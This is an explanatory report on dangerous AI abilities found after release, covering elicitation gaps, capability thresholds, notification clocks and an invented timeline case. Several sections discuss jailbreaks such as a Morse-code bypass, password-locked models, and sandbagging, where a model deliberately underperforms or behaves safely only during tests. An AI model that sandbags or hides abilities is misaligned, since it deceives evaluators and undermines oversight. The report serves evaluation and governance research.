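# When an AI model's dangerous ability is discovered only after release: dating the crossing, starting the notification clock and assigning the duty

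## What is the problem with an ability found after release?

Companies that build the most advanced AI models test them before release for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems or helping a novice make a biological weapon. If the results stay below a level set beforehand, the company releases the model with ordinary safeguards. Outside researchers, customers, governments and criminals then use it, some with better methods than the developer had, and occasionally one of them gets it to do something it failed to do in the developer's tests. The developer then has a model in wide use that it released because of a test result that no longer holds. Where the law requires dangerous abilities to be reported, someone may also have to notify a regulator.

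### Thresholds and the tests behind them

A capability threshold is a level of ability, set in advance, at which developers or regulators treat a model as dangerous enough to require safeguards or a report. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes it from compute thresholds and risk thresholds. A compute threshold is based on the computing power used in training, which is easy to measure but only loosely related to danger. A risk threshold sets how likely and how severe a harm may be. This is closer to what people care about, but nobody can yet estimate risk reliably. For now, the paper advises companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds when deciding what to release.

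Companies' safety policies usually state a threshold in a sentence. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, gives the example of a model that could help people with only basic technical training to make and use weapons of mass destruction. Someone then has to turn that sentence into a test. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps for cyberattacks, which are to settle which decision the test will serve, describe the attacker and the attack, identify the abilities that would make the critical difference, and set the level at which they become dangerous. Its worked example concerns software developers without security training working at a power plant or similar site. The ability that matters there is moving from machine to machine inside the network while still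 running malicious code, and one possible threshold is doing so without being detected by standard security tools. Gekker and colleagues want experts to agree on the threshold while the test is being designed, because disagreement about it does far more damage once the scores are in.

Many cyber tests use capture-the-flag tasks, in which the model must find and submit a piece of text hidden in a target system. A program can score these in bulk. Slower methods include having experts probe the model by hand, or comparing novices who have the model with novices who have only the internet. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests such models, estimates a few days for a light automated round and several weeks for a full expert one. A release schedule limits the time available for this testing, but people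 who use the model afterwards have no such limit.

### Why a low score settles little

Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show what it can do. A finished model is a very large set of numbers, its weights, and what comes out of them depends heavily on how someone uses them. There are four main means:

- Prompting is the choice of what to put in the request. A prompt may tell the model to break a task into steps, or show it worked examples.
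- A scaffold is software around the model that gives it tools, memory, plans or repeated attempts without changing its weights. For a cyber task it might supply a command line, feed error messages back to the model and decide when to start afresh.
- Fine-tuning is further training of the finished model on a small amount of data. This does change the weights.
- Inference compute is the computing power spent while the model is answering. More of it buys longer reasoning, or more separate attempts from which to pick the best.

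AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research estimating that the gains can be as large as those from five to twenty times more training compute.

A test score depends on both the model and the effort made to elicit the ability. Let s(m, e) be the score that model m reaches under elicitation effort e. If the developer's effort is e₁ and a better effort is e₂, the elicitation gap is s(m, e₂) − s(m, e₁). The danger depends on the highest score across all the efforts that users might make, which is at least s(m, e₁) and may be much higher. One genuine success above the threshold, under any effort, shows that the model can reach it, but even fifty failures don't rule out success under an effort that nobody has tried. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) argues that a claim about what a model can do, made without saying how the ability was elicited, is really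 a claim about one testing configuration.

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) concludes that tests can establish lower bounds on a model's ability but not upper bounds. The main reason it gives is that there is no principled way to tell whether a tester has got the most out of a model. When a model scores low, the tester cannot tell whether it has reached its limit or is more capable but was tested in a poor scaffold.

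Testers can partly address this problem by watching how a model's score changes as they increase its inference compute. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports such tests and treats a score that is still rising when the budget runs out as a lower bound. In one test, a practice network called "The Last Ones" that would take a human expert about twenty hours to work through, no model succeeded with less than 30 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). A tester with a smaller budget would have recorded a failure. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) criticises the many published scores that rest on a single tight budget for the same reason. If a score stops rising, that suggests more compute won't help, but a scaffold that nobody has written yet might still raise it.

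A high score can also mislead. If the test tasks were in the training data, the model may be reciting answers, as Gekker and colleagues point out. AISI adds that a tester who tunes a scaffold on the same tasks used for scoring will overestimate the model. A high score also supports predictions only about similar tasks, and real attacks may be harder than the test or, as Barnett and Thiergart stress, easier. A surprising high score is therefore a reason to repeat the test, preferably on tasks that weren't used for tuning. If the result holds up, earlier failures don't count against it, however many there were.

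Researchers broadly accept this asymmetry. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful ability, and that unexpected abilities are often discovered only after a system is in use. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still states that the worst behaviour found in testing is typically a lower bound on the worst possible, and notes that some developers have been unable to rule out harmful biological, chemical or cyber abilities in their own models.

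A serious reply is that a developer needs to know only what the people with access will manage to get out of a model, not everything it could ever do. *When does capability elicitation bound risk* treats testers as stand-ins for users. If the testers are at least as dangerous as the users they replace, their failure to elicit a dangerous ability puts an upper limit on the risk. Barnett and Thiergart accept this argument in principle for misuse by people, but they think current testing falls well short of that standard.

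Testing before release may not show how dangerous a model will become. *When does capability elicitation bound risk* acknowledges that scaffolds and training methods might improve radically after release and make an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download and run, much more dangerous. Testers can outdo current attackers, but to outdo future ones they must forecast these improvements, and Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, doubt that developers can do so fully. Performance depends strongly on finding the best scaffold, which the developer may not find before release, and once somebody finds it, the method spreads freely. Frontier Model Forum likewise expects that abilities unattainable at launch may become attainable months later, which is one reason to leave a safety margin below the threshold.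 METR (2024), a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, also counts the developer's own continued work among the sources of later gains.

### Late-found abilities and safeguard bypasses

People also sometimes get dangerous help from a released model through a safeguard bypass, which means getting the model to do something its developer knows it can do and has tried to block. The familiar form is the jailbreak, a prompt that gets the model to answer a request it would normally refuse. From outside, a jailbreak and a late-found ability can look identical, because in both cases a model that seemed safe has produced something dangerous.

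Goemans and colleagues call a bypassed safeguard a mitigation failure and an ability discovered late an elicitation failure. After a bypass, the developer's estimate of the model's ability still stands, and the developer needs to repair the safeguard. A late discovery means the estimate was too low, so the developer had no reason to think the safeguards for the higher level were needed and may never have built them.

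A new ability can be hard to tell apart from a safeguard bypass because refusals hide ability. A model that declines a task and a model that cannot do it both score zero. Frontier Model Forum therefore describes developers keeping special versions of their models for testing, with the refusals largely trained away, and checking whether a low score reflects a refusal or deliberate underperformance rather than a real limit. AISI lists breaking safeguards among its elicitation methods for the same reason. A workable way to classify a case is to check whether the developer's own test, run with refusals removed, had already shown the ability. If it had, an outsider who later reaches the ability has found a bypass. If it had not, the ability is new, even if the outsider had to jailbreak the model to reach it. If the developer tested only the version that refuses, nobody can tell from its records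 which of the two it is.

The 2025 *Singapore Consensus* shows how easily a newly discovered ability can be confused with a new way to bypass safeguards. Its example of a discovery made only after release is a system that consistently gave bomb-making instructions when asked in Morse code. This is probably closer to a bypass, because the developer had presumably blocked such instructions knowing that the model could produce them. The developer may not have known, however, that the model was fluent in Morse code.

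### What a notification duty needs

A notification duty legally requires a party that knows of a danger to tell someone who can act, usually a public authority. Notice given before release can delay or prevent it. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a company whose model exceeds a risk threshold might have to notify its board or the regulator, which could hold a veto. Notice given after release is too late for that, but the regulator can still press the developer to restrict access. Owners of exposed computer systems can repair them, and testers can try the same method on similar models, which may well share the ability. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, so much of the remaining protection comes from early warning.

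Any duty to notify within a set period, such as fifteen days, needs a starting event that can be dated. The notification clock is the period that runs from that event. The rule must also specify who has to report. When an ability is discovered late, knowledge and control are often split between the finder (whoever first gets the model to show the ability) and the developer. The finder has the result, while the developer has the test history and, unless the weights are public, the means to restrict the model. If the rule names neither of them, each can assume that the other has reported.

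### An invented example

The following case is invented, and the rest of this report uses the same dates for it. A developer has set a capability threshold at a score of 50% on a fixed set of cyber tasks.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 January | Training ends |
| 15 February | The developer tests the model and measures 31% |
| 1 March | The developer releases the model |
| 20 July | A new scaffold becomes public |
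| 3 September | An outside laboratory gets 58% from the model with that scaffold, and then repeats the result |
| 10 September | The laboratory tells the developer |
| 24 September | The developer reproduces the result |
| 1 October | The developer declares the threshold crossed |
| 8 October | The developer publishes the finding |

The case is simpler than most real ones would be. The threshold is a number, so nobody has to argue about whether the model "significantly helps" an attacker. We know no safeguard blocked the model in February, because it attempted the tasks and failed most of them. The weights are the same in September as in January. The finder is honest and reports within a week, whereas a criminal would have told no one. The elicitation gap is at least 27 percentage points, since a better scaffold might get more than 58%.

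Even so, whether a report is late depends on which date starts the clock. Suppose a rule allows fifteen days for a report and the publication of 8 October counts as one. The report is twenty days late if the clock starts with the laboratory's result on 3 September, and thirteen days late if it starts when the developer heard of that result. It is one day early if the clock starts when the developer reproduced the result, and eight days early if it starts with the declaration of 1 October. If the clock starts at the end of training, the deadline was 25 January, before the developer had tested anything.

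It is also unclear who is responsible. For a week in September, the laboratory knew about the model's dangerous ability and the developer did not. Whoever published the scaffold in July made the result possible, perhaps without ever running this model.

On which of these dates did the model cross the threshold, and which of them starts the notification clock? Does the duty to report fall on the developer or on the laboratory that drew the ability out?

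## How much can later elicitation raise what a fixed model can do?

In the invented case, a scaffold published in July raises a model's score from 31% to 58% without changing its weights. Researchers have measured gains of about that size on real models, though mostly in coding, puzzles and reasoning rather than in dangerous abilities. The size of the gain depends equally on what the later user adds and on how good the earlier test was.

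### Three kinds of gain

Goemans and colleagues use the term "non-model gain" for any improvement that doesn't come from a better base model, meaning the trained model with nothing built around it. They sort these gains by what the user adds.

Inference gain comes from more inference compute, which lets the model check its steps and correct mistakes. In one of the paper's examples, the small open-weight model Qwen3-4B matched o3-mini, a larger reasoning model from OpenAI, after researchers had the smaller model repeatedly combine its own draft answers into better ones. Extra compute did little for older models. It became useful when developers used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, to train models that could reason at length.

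Systems gain comes from tools, elaborate prompts, scaffolds and fine-tuning for a narrow use. Google's Big Sleep connects a language model to a code browser and a debugger, so the model can look up the relevant source files, run the program and check whether it fails. According to Goemans and colleagues, it was the first agent built on a language model to discover a zero-day, a security flaw unknown to the software's makers.

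Asset gain comes from combining the model with something its developer and testers didn't have, such as classified data on pathogens, undisclosed software flaws or specialised hardware. In a hypothetical example, a government combines a model with its classified weapons protocols and gets dangerous help that no outside test could have revealed. The paper concedes that secrecy makes such gains very hard to estimate. Its only indication of their possible size is that some specialised datasets have improved models as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute would. Few people hold restricted assets, but almost anyone can pay for more tokens or download a scaffold.

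A real attack system would probably combine these gains. For example, a cyber agent might use its tools to examine a target and a large token budget to try many exploits.

### Comparisons that change the model as well

To measure an elicitation gap, a tester has to keep the model the same and change only the effort. Many before-and-after figures don't meet this condition, sometimes because a model's weights change while its name stays the same. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and of a newer checkpoint (a saved version of the weights) that AISI received later. The newer checkpoint was the first model to complete both of AISI's practice networks. It solved one of them, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten attempts, and no model had solved that network before. Because the weights had changed, the result doesn't show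 how much more AISI could have got from the older checkpoint, though someone going by the name alone would count it as later elicitation.

Fine-tuning by an outside user is harder to classify because it starts from the released model but alters the weights. Whether it reveals an ability or teaches a new one is a separate question.

### Measurements from 2023 and 2024

Gains on different tests are hard to compare, because ten points on a maths test and ten points on a quiz may represent very different amounts of progress. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, converted them into one unit, the compute-equivalent gain. It is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement without the new technique. The calculation has four steps:

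1. Measure the performance p of a model trained with compute C.
2. Measure its performance p* with the technique added.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that an ordinary model would need to reach p*.
4. Divide C′ by C.

Toolformer fine-tuned a model with about 6 billion parameters to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and two other tools. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the model's training took 1.5 × 10²² operations. On tests of factual knowledge, maths and dates, the fine-tuned model beat GPT-3, which had taken about 3.1 × 10²³. An ordinary model would therefore need at least GPT-3's training compute to match it, so the fine-tuning was equivalent to increasing training compute more than 20-fold. It used roughly 0.1% as much compute as the original training. On translation, the fine-tuned model showed no significant improvement even though it had a translation tool, so the equivalent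 increase there was about 1-fold, or no gain.

Most techniques in the survey had a gain above 5, and some had a gain above 20. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training, although a few techniques made each answer a hundred times more expensive. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and place little confidence in any single estimate. The Toolformer calculation also compares models from different families, so part of the difference may come from how their developers trained them. The gain from step-by-step prompting was smaller when Davidson and colleagues recalculated it with newer models.

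The survey is also the source of the thousandfold figure for asset gain. Its gains above 1,000 involved either fine-tuning on examples of people following instructions, or fine-tuning on cleaned scientific text combined with taking the most common of many answers. Neither method depended on government secrets, so these gains are weak evidence about what classified data would add.

In March 2024 METR reported testing agents built from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 on 195 tasks, which included repairing servers, writing small programs, answering research questions with web access and completing two beginner's hacking exercises. With a simple scaffold, the raw version of GPT-4, before OpenAI had trained it to follow instructions, succeeded on 5% of the tasks. The version OpenAI released in June 2023 succeeded on 30%. OpenAI had retrained the model in between, so this large gain doesn't show how much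 elicitation can improve a fixed model.

METR then kept the June version and improved the software around it. It changed the message format and added tools for browsing, editing files and structured reasoning. In the most elaborate version, the model proposed eight actions at every step, and a second model, trained on nearly 9,000 human ratings, picked the best. The success rate rose from 30% to 38%, each with a margin of error of six points, so the difference was not statistically significant. METR tentatively concluded that it isn't easy to raise a model's ability dramatically once someone has competently fine-tuned it to act as an agent. But METR had tried only some of the obvious techniques, and it could fine-tune only through OpenAI's restricted interface.

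The spread was much larger on SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can repair a described fault in a real software project. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) looked at the scores that outside teams had obtained from GPT-4 on a subset called SWE-bench Lite. The model scored 2.7% with an early scaffold that retrieved relevant text for it, and 28.3% with a later scaffold called CodeR.

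METR found a gain of 8 points and the SWE-bench teams found nearly 26, probably because their baselines differed. METR's simplest agent could already run commands and see the results, and it outperformed two popular open-source scaffolds. The SWE-bench gain is measured from a method that later ones far outperformed. The size of an elicitation gap therefore depends as much on the first test as on the model. A developer that tested with a good agent can expect the next scaffold to add less than one that tested with a poor agent.

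The same OpenAI article reports that GPT-4o's score doubled for a reason unrelated to elicitation. With the same scaffold, the model scored 16% on the original SWE-bench and 33.2% on a revised version, from which human reviewers had removed tasks with vague descriptions or tests that rejected correct repairs. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), by February 2026 the revised version was increasingly contaminated, meaning that its tasks had entered training data. Contamination distorts comparisons between older and newer models more than comparisons of one model under two scaffolds, because whatever a single model has memorised is available in both runs.

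### Larger token budgets

In 2024, METR's agents stopped improving by the time they had used 500,000 tokens on a task. Newer models keep improving with a hundred times as many tokens, at least on difficult cyber tasks.

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests that AISI and the security company Irregular ran on models released before and during November 2025. Each organisation used part of its own private set of cyber tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, where a turn is one round of action by the model. Both used some form of compaction, which replaces the older part of a long record with a summary so that the model can continue past the amount of text it can take in at once. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Older models also gained from larger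 budgets, but less than newer ones did.

In these tests the success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget. It was about a + b log₂ T, where T is the number of tokens and b is the gain from each doubling. Going from 10 million to 50 million tokens therefore adds about as much as going from 2 million to 10 million, at five times the price. Finding the top of the curve is expensive for a tester, because a reliable estimate takes many tasks and several attempts at each. But an attacker who cares about one target pays only for attempts on that target, and at the 50-million limit each attempt cost AISI about $10 on average and never more than $60.

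In July 2026 AISI expressed the effect as a time horizon, the length of task a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. For one recent model, the horizon on cyber tasks rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours with 50 million. For the most advanced models, it rose from roughly 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour figure is probably imprecise, because in May the longest task in AISI's set took an expert 12 hours. The increase still makes sense, because longer tasks need more tokens. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and those matter most for a danger threshold.

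These comparisons hold the model fixed, since only the budget changes along each curve. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, the technical paper behind much of this work, deliberately used simple methods. It gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI the same scaffold on tests of software engineering, maths, medicine and expert knowledge, allowed up to 999 submissions per attempt, and added AISI's existing cyber data. A determined user who tailored the scaffold to each task might get more out of the same models.

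The cyber runs may overstate the models' ability because the models received feedback after each submission on whether they had succeeded. Real attackers often get similar feedback from the target, since they can see whether a break-in worked. In other fields, feedback is weaker. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, AISI found that every model stopped improving within the usual budget, and it suggests that extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work. If so, the cyber results are a poor guide to biological thresholds, since a model can't test a laboratory procedure by running it on a computer.

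### Different software around the same model

Changing the scaffold can improve a model's performance more than adding compute, and can also make the model cheaper to run. The clearest recent evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of two-dimensional puzzle games in which the player must work out the rules and the goal without instructions. It tests reasoning, and no developer would treat a high score as dangerous in itself.

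OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a re-test of GPT-5.6 Sol, an existing model that had scored surprisingly badly. OpenAI's staff read through its attempts and traced much of the poor performance to the benchmark's official harness (a scaffold used for testing). The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. It also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. For the re-test, OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old moves instead of deleting them. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens.

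OpenAI has an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, found a similar effect when it tested a later OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results from two harnesses on the same unpublished games. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and summarises long histories. The "reasoning effort" setting controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

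| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

ARC Prize's headline figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, are the best results from each harness, at different effort settings. When both harnesses use the same setting, the gap is 36 points at maximum effort and 45 at high effort. The better result also cost less, at about $19,000 for the whole set compared with $26,000. Astra scored higher in the Provider Adapter with reasoning switched off than in the Standard harness at maximum effort.

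News reports often compare Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW, a technology news site that had itself published the comparison, pointed out in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that the two scores came from different harnesses. The 92-point difference reflects both a better model and better software. On the Standard harness alone, the two models differ by about 55 points.

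The Sol case also reverses the situation in the invented example. OpenAI's own products already used the settings that tripled the score, so the outside testers were the ones who underestimated the model. A regulator who relied only on independent tests would have underestimated it too.

Other models may soon do much of the work of writing scaffolds. Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI4AI at Test-Time*, had stronger models write scaffolds for a weaker one, GPT-5.4-mini, without changing its weights. The test questions were about what characters in a story believe, want or think that others believe. Each builder model received 195 questions with answers, wrote a scaffold, looked at the errors and revised it. The researchers then ran the finished scaffold on the full set of 3,900 questions. The best one raised the average score from 0.49 to 0.91, and every combination of builder and coding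 software produced some improvement. Builders set to reason harder wrote better scaffolds. An old model may therefore gain from each new generation of models, long after its developer has stopped working on it.

It is less clear how much of this improvement came from GPT-5.4-mini itself. Qian and colleagues found that much of it came from moving unreliable reasoning into ordinary program code, sorting questions by type and enforcing the answer format. On one of the four tests, the best harnesses reduced the questions to fixed rules. A program that follows such rules would solve the task with almost any model, or with none. Anyone who claims that a scaffold has taken a model over a threshold should therefore run the same scaffold with a much weaker model. If the weaker model also passes, the dangerous ability comes mostly from the scaffold. In the invented case, the outside laboratory repeated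 its result but didn't run this check.

GPT-5.4-mini gained more from these harnesses than the stronger Gemini-3.5-flash did, but AISI's newer models gained more from extra tokens than its older ones. These findings can both be right, because a harness that does the difficult part helps a weak model most, while a large token budget helps only a model that can use the extra tokens. The stronger model in the harness study also had less room to improve.

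### Does the base model still set the limit?

Goemans and colleagues consider the objection that the base model still limits what anyone can build on it. Big Sleep and other well-known demonstrations used models at or near the frontier. If a scaffold needs a good model to work well, regulators could keep focusing on the few companies that train such models.

Several results support the objection. METR's better scaffolds added little to GPT-4, and extra tokens didn't raise HealthBench scores. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026), which covers more models, estimated upper limits on accuracy from the open-weight models on a public leaderboard, then tested newer models against those limits. The limits held on most tasks, but several newer models exceeded them on the hardest level of a maths test. This support is limited because the researchers ran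 standard benchmark software and didn't try to build the best scaffold for each model.

Goemans and colleagues reply that more people can achieve dangerous results as widely available abilities improve, even if frontier models remain the most capable. They add that they want to supplement model regulation, not replace it. They mostly accept the objection and turn to a different problem, the number of people who could do harm.

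A test before release gives only a lower bound on what the released model can do. GPT-5.6 Sol had the same limit when it scored 13.3% as when it scored 38.3%. The objection is a good reason not to assume that any old model can pass any threshold if people try hard enough, but it is no reason to think that the developer's own test came close to the model's limit.

### Has a released model crossed a danger threshold this way?

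With the model held fixed, measured gains range from 8 points in METR's experiment to about 25 for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-4 and 36 or more for Astra. The 27-point gain in the invented case is well within that range. It may still be more than a careful developer should expect, because the largest gains came from replacing a test setup that was old or badly suited to the model. People are also more likely to publish a scaffold that works than one that adds nothing.

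In their studies, Goemans and colleagues, AISI, METR and OpenAI name no released model that later elicitation took above a danger threshold after its developer had judged it to be below. AISI gives a hypothetical example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, and notes that such a shift could cross a threshold. Without a real case, nobody can yet say how often these crossings happen. The lack of a named case is weak evidence that they are rare, since a criminal who found one would have no reason to report it.

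The closest real event that Goemans and colleagues describe is an espionage campaign from the autumn of 2025, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex scaffold around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The campaign shows that a capable attacker will build such a scaffold around a released product. To count it as a crossing, we would also need three things the paper doesn't give: Anthropic's earlier score on a comparable test, the threshold that applied to it, and evidence that the group got past that threshold with the same weights.

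## Did the model have the ability all along?

The invented model scored 31% in February and 58% in September with the same weights. If it could already do the harder tasks in February, the developer released a dangerous model after an inadequate test. If the scaffold did the difficult part, the test measured the model accurately, and somebody later built a dangerous system around it. To decide between these accounts, we need to know what it means for a model to have an ability that nobody has seen.

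### What it means to have an ability

According to a long tradition in philosophy, a person can do whatever they would succeed at if they tried. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, adapt this idea to language models. On their account, a model can do a task if, under some conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever its output is aimed at that task.

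The definition requires reliability in order to rule out luck. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program that picks every word fragment at random. It has some chance of producing any correct answer, but hardly anyone would say it has the ability. They don't specify how reliable a model must be, and they accept that for a harmful ability even one success may be a concern. In the invented case, the developer's threshold of 50% determines how reliable the model must be.

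The phrase "some conditions" separates ability from performance. Someone who can tell a Ming vase from a forgery still has that skill in a badly lit room, even if they get every vase wrong there. Likewise, a model that fails with one prompt and succeeds with another had the ability all along.

The requirement that the output be aimed at the task rules out answers that are correct by coincidence. Suppose a user tells a model to answer 57 whatever the question, then asks for the sum of 23 and 34. The answer is correct, but the model hasn't added the numbers. Harding and Sharadin propose a test in which the output should change when the tester changes something that matters to the task, such as one of the numbers, and stay the same when the tester changes something that doesn't, such as the wording. If the output passes, they describe the model as "trying", in a thin sense that doesn't require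 it to have intentions.

This account also applies to refusals. Safety training mostly changes how often a model attempts a harmful task and has little effect on how often its attempts succeed. A tester should therefore count only the outputs that are attempts. If a model attempts 20 of 100 tasks and solves 12, its raw score is 12%, but it solves 60% of the tasks it attempts. Harding and Sharadin warn against concluding much when the attempts cover only a narrow range of tasks.

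The account has difficulties, some of which Harding and Sharadin raise themselves. If safety training is so effective that no prompt gets the model to attempt a certain task, it may still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, yet it seems natural to say that the training removed the ability. As a possible fix, they suggest requiring that the model have some real probability of doing whatever would lead to success. Their test also can't distinguish two internal processes that always give the same outputs, and for tasks such as translation it is hard to find a change that doesn't matter.

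The phrase "some conditions" also sets no limit on the effort needed to find them. Failed tests never disprove an ability, so a regulator who relied on this definition alone could never clear a model.

The alternative is to count only demonstrated performance. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) comes close to this view when it defines capability as a model's consistent pattern of results across groups of similar test items. The definition suits the paper's aim of finding weak areas that developers can repair with new training data, and anyone can check the record. Applied to safety thresholds, though, it would mean that the invented model gained an ability in September even though nothing in it had changed. A developer could also keep a model below a threshold by testing it less. For safety thresholds, it makes more sense to treat test results as evidence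 of an ability than as the ability itself.

### What prompts, scaffolds and fine-tuning change

A prompt doesn't change the model, but it can contain the answer. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) says that a model has an ability if some reasonable prompt gets it to perform well, and that a prompt is reasonable if it doesn't effectively supply the ability. For example, it's reasonable to ask a model to translate French words as a professional translator would, but not to paste a French–English dictionary into the prompt.

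Harding and Sharadin's test can detect whether a model relies on the dictionary if the tester chooses the right change. The tester puts a wrong entry in the dictionary and asks for that word again. A model that can translate French without the dictionary may still give the correct translation, while one that only looks words up will repeat the error.

A scaffold adds outside parts without changing the weights. Harding and Sharadin identify a model by its weights and architecture, so they usually count tools and prompts among the conditions. They admit that this is largely a convention, and they would treat a very complex scaffold as a change to the architecture that creates a new model. They also distinguish what a model can do from what people can do with it. A model that can't write malware alone might still be dangerous because it could help an inexperienced programmer write it.

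Fine-tuning changes the weights and may add knowledge. Harding and Sharadin consider the fine-tuned model to be, strictly, a different model, because fine-tuning a model differs only in degree from using its weights as the starting point for a new one. Success after fine-tuning is still indirect evidence about the original model if the fine-tuning took very little computing power compared with the original training. They suggest measuring how hard the ability is to elicit by how much computing power the fine-tuning requires.

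Greenblatt and colleagues count a model as having an ability only if prompts can bring it out. They acknowledge that this leaves out abilities a user could easily get by fine-tuning, which matters most for open-weight models.

### Experiments on revealing and teaching

To study whether fine-tuning reveals an ability or teaches it, researchers need a model they know has the ability. Greenblatt and colleagues built such models by training a strong model to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. For coding, a Deepseek model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) imitated a Pythia model with 1 billion. The researchers then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password.

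On coding and maths, fine-tuning on a single good solution often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 solutions worked little better than four. Recovering it on multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because each answer carries little information. Training on one group of problems also brought good performance on others, so the model wasn't just copying what it had been shown.

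Fine-tuning didn't always recover the full hidden ability. When the examples came from a weaker model, performance stayed below the hidden level however many examples the researchers used. On a task that involved explaining faults in code, performance stayed far below that level even with good examples. A model can therefore have an ability that a reasonable attempt at fine-tuning doesn't fully bring out.

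The models were small by current standards, and the researchers had deliberately hidden the abilities. An ability that nobody hid might be harder or easier to recover. The experiment shows that an existing ability often takes very little data to bring out, but it doesn't prove that every ability brought out with little data already existed.

Jain, Kirk and Lubana (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, looked inside models during fine-tuning and found that it rarely altered the underlying abilities. It usually added a thin "wrapper" that made an ability seem to have disappeared, and a few steps of further training on a related task brought the ability back. They warn that someone can accidentally remove a model's safety training this way by fine-tuning it on data that looks unrelated. In such a case, the added data can't have supplied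 the dangerous ability.

A model may also score low because it deliberately underperforms on tests, which researchers call sandbagging. Greenblatt and colleagues discuss developers who might hide a model's abilities from auditors, as Volkswagen hid its cars' emissions. They also discuss a future model that has aims of its own and behaves safely only during tests. Proof of sandbagging strengthens the claim that the ability was there all along, because a model can hold back only what it could otherwise do. In Harding and Sharadin's terms, the failures don't count against the ability, since the output wasn't aimed at the task. But a low score alone doesn't show that the model held back, so there has to be separate evidence, such as a much higher score when the prompt disguises the test or a sudden recovery after a few training examples.

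### How much information does the change add?

One way to tell whether fine-tuning reveals an ability or teaches it is to limit how much information the fine-tuning can add. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports experiments that trained only a small, randomly chosen set of a model's parameters. Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to half of the performance difference between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one. Training between thousands and tens of thousands recovered 95%. A hundred parameters at 32 bits each hold at most 400 bytes. That could hardly store a new field of knowledge, so most of the ability that appeared must have been in the model already.

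Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, measure the added information directly. Their method uses the link between prediction and compression: the better a model predicts an answer, the fewer bits it takes to record that answer. The calculation runs as follows:

1. Before the model trains on each example, record how many bits its correct answer takes. For example i this is ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ), where θᵢ₋₁ stands for the weights at that point, xᵢ for the question and yᵢ for the answer.
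2. Add these up over all n examples to get the total, MDL.
3. After training, measure the average number of bits that the finished model needs for a new answer, L.
4. Subtract n × L from the total. The result, MDL − nL, is the excess description length, or EDL.

EDL estimates how much useful information the model absorbed from the examples. Suppose two models begin at 8 bits per answer and end at 1. One takes 8 bits for the first answer and 1 bit for each of the next 99, so its EDL is 107 − 100 = 7 bits. The other improves steadily over 1,000 answers and averages 3.5 bits above its final level, so its EDL is 3,500 bits. Both improved by the same amount, but the first model's low EDL suggests that it already had the ability.

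Donoway and colleagues explain that one example can have such a large effect because a model may be able to do a task without having identified which task the user wants. Asked what 2 + 2 is, it could answer "4" or "a simple addition problem". One example shows which kind of answer is right, and the model is already able to produce it.

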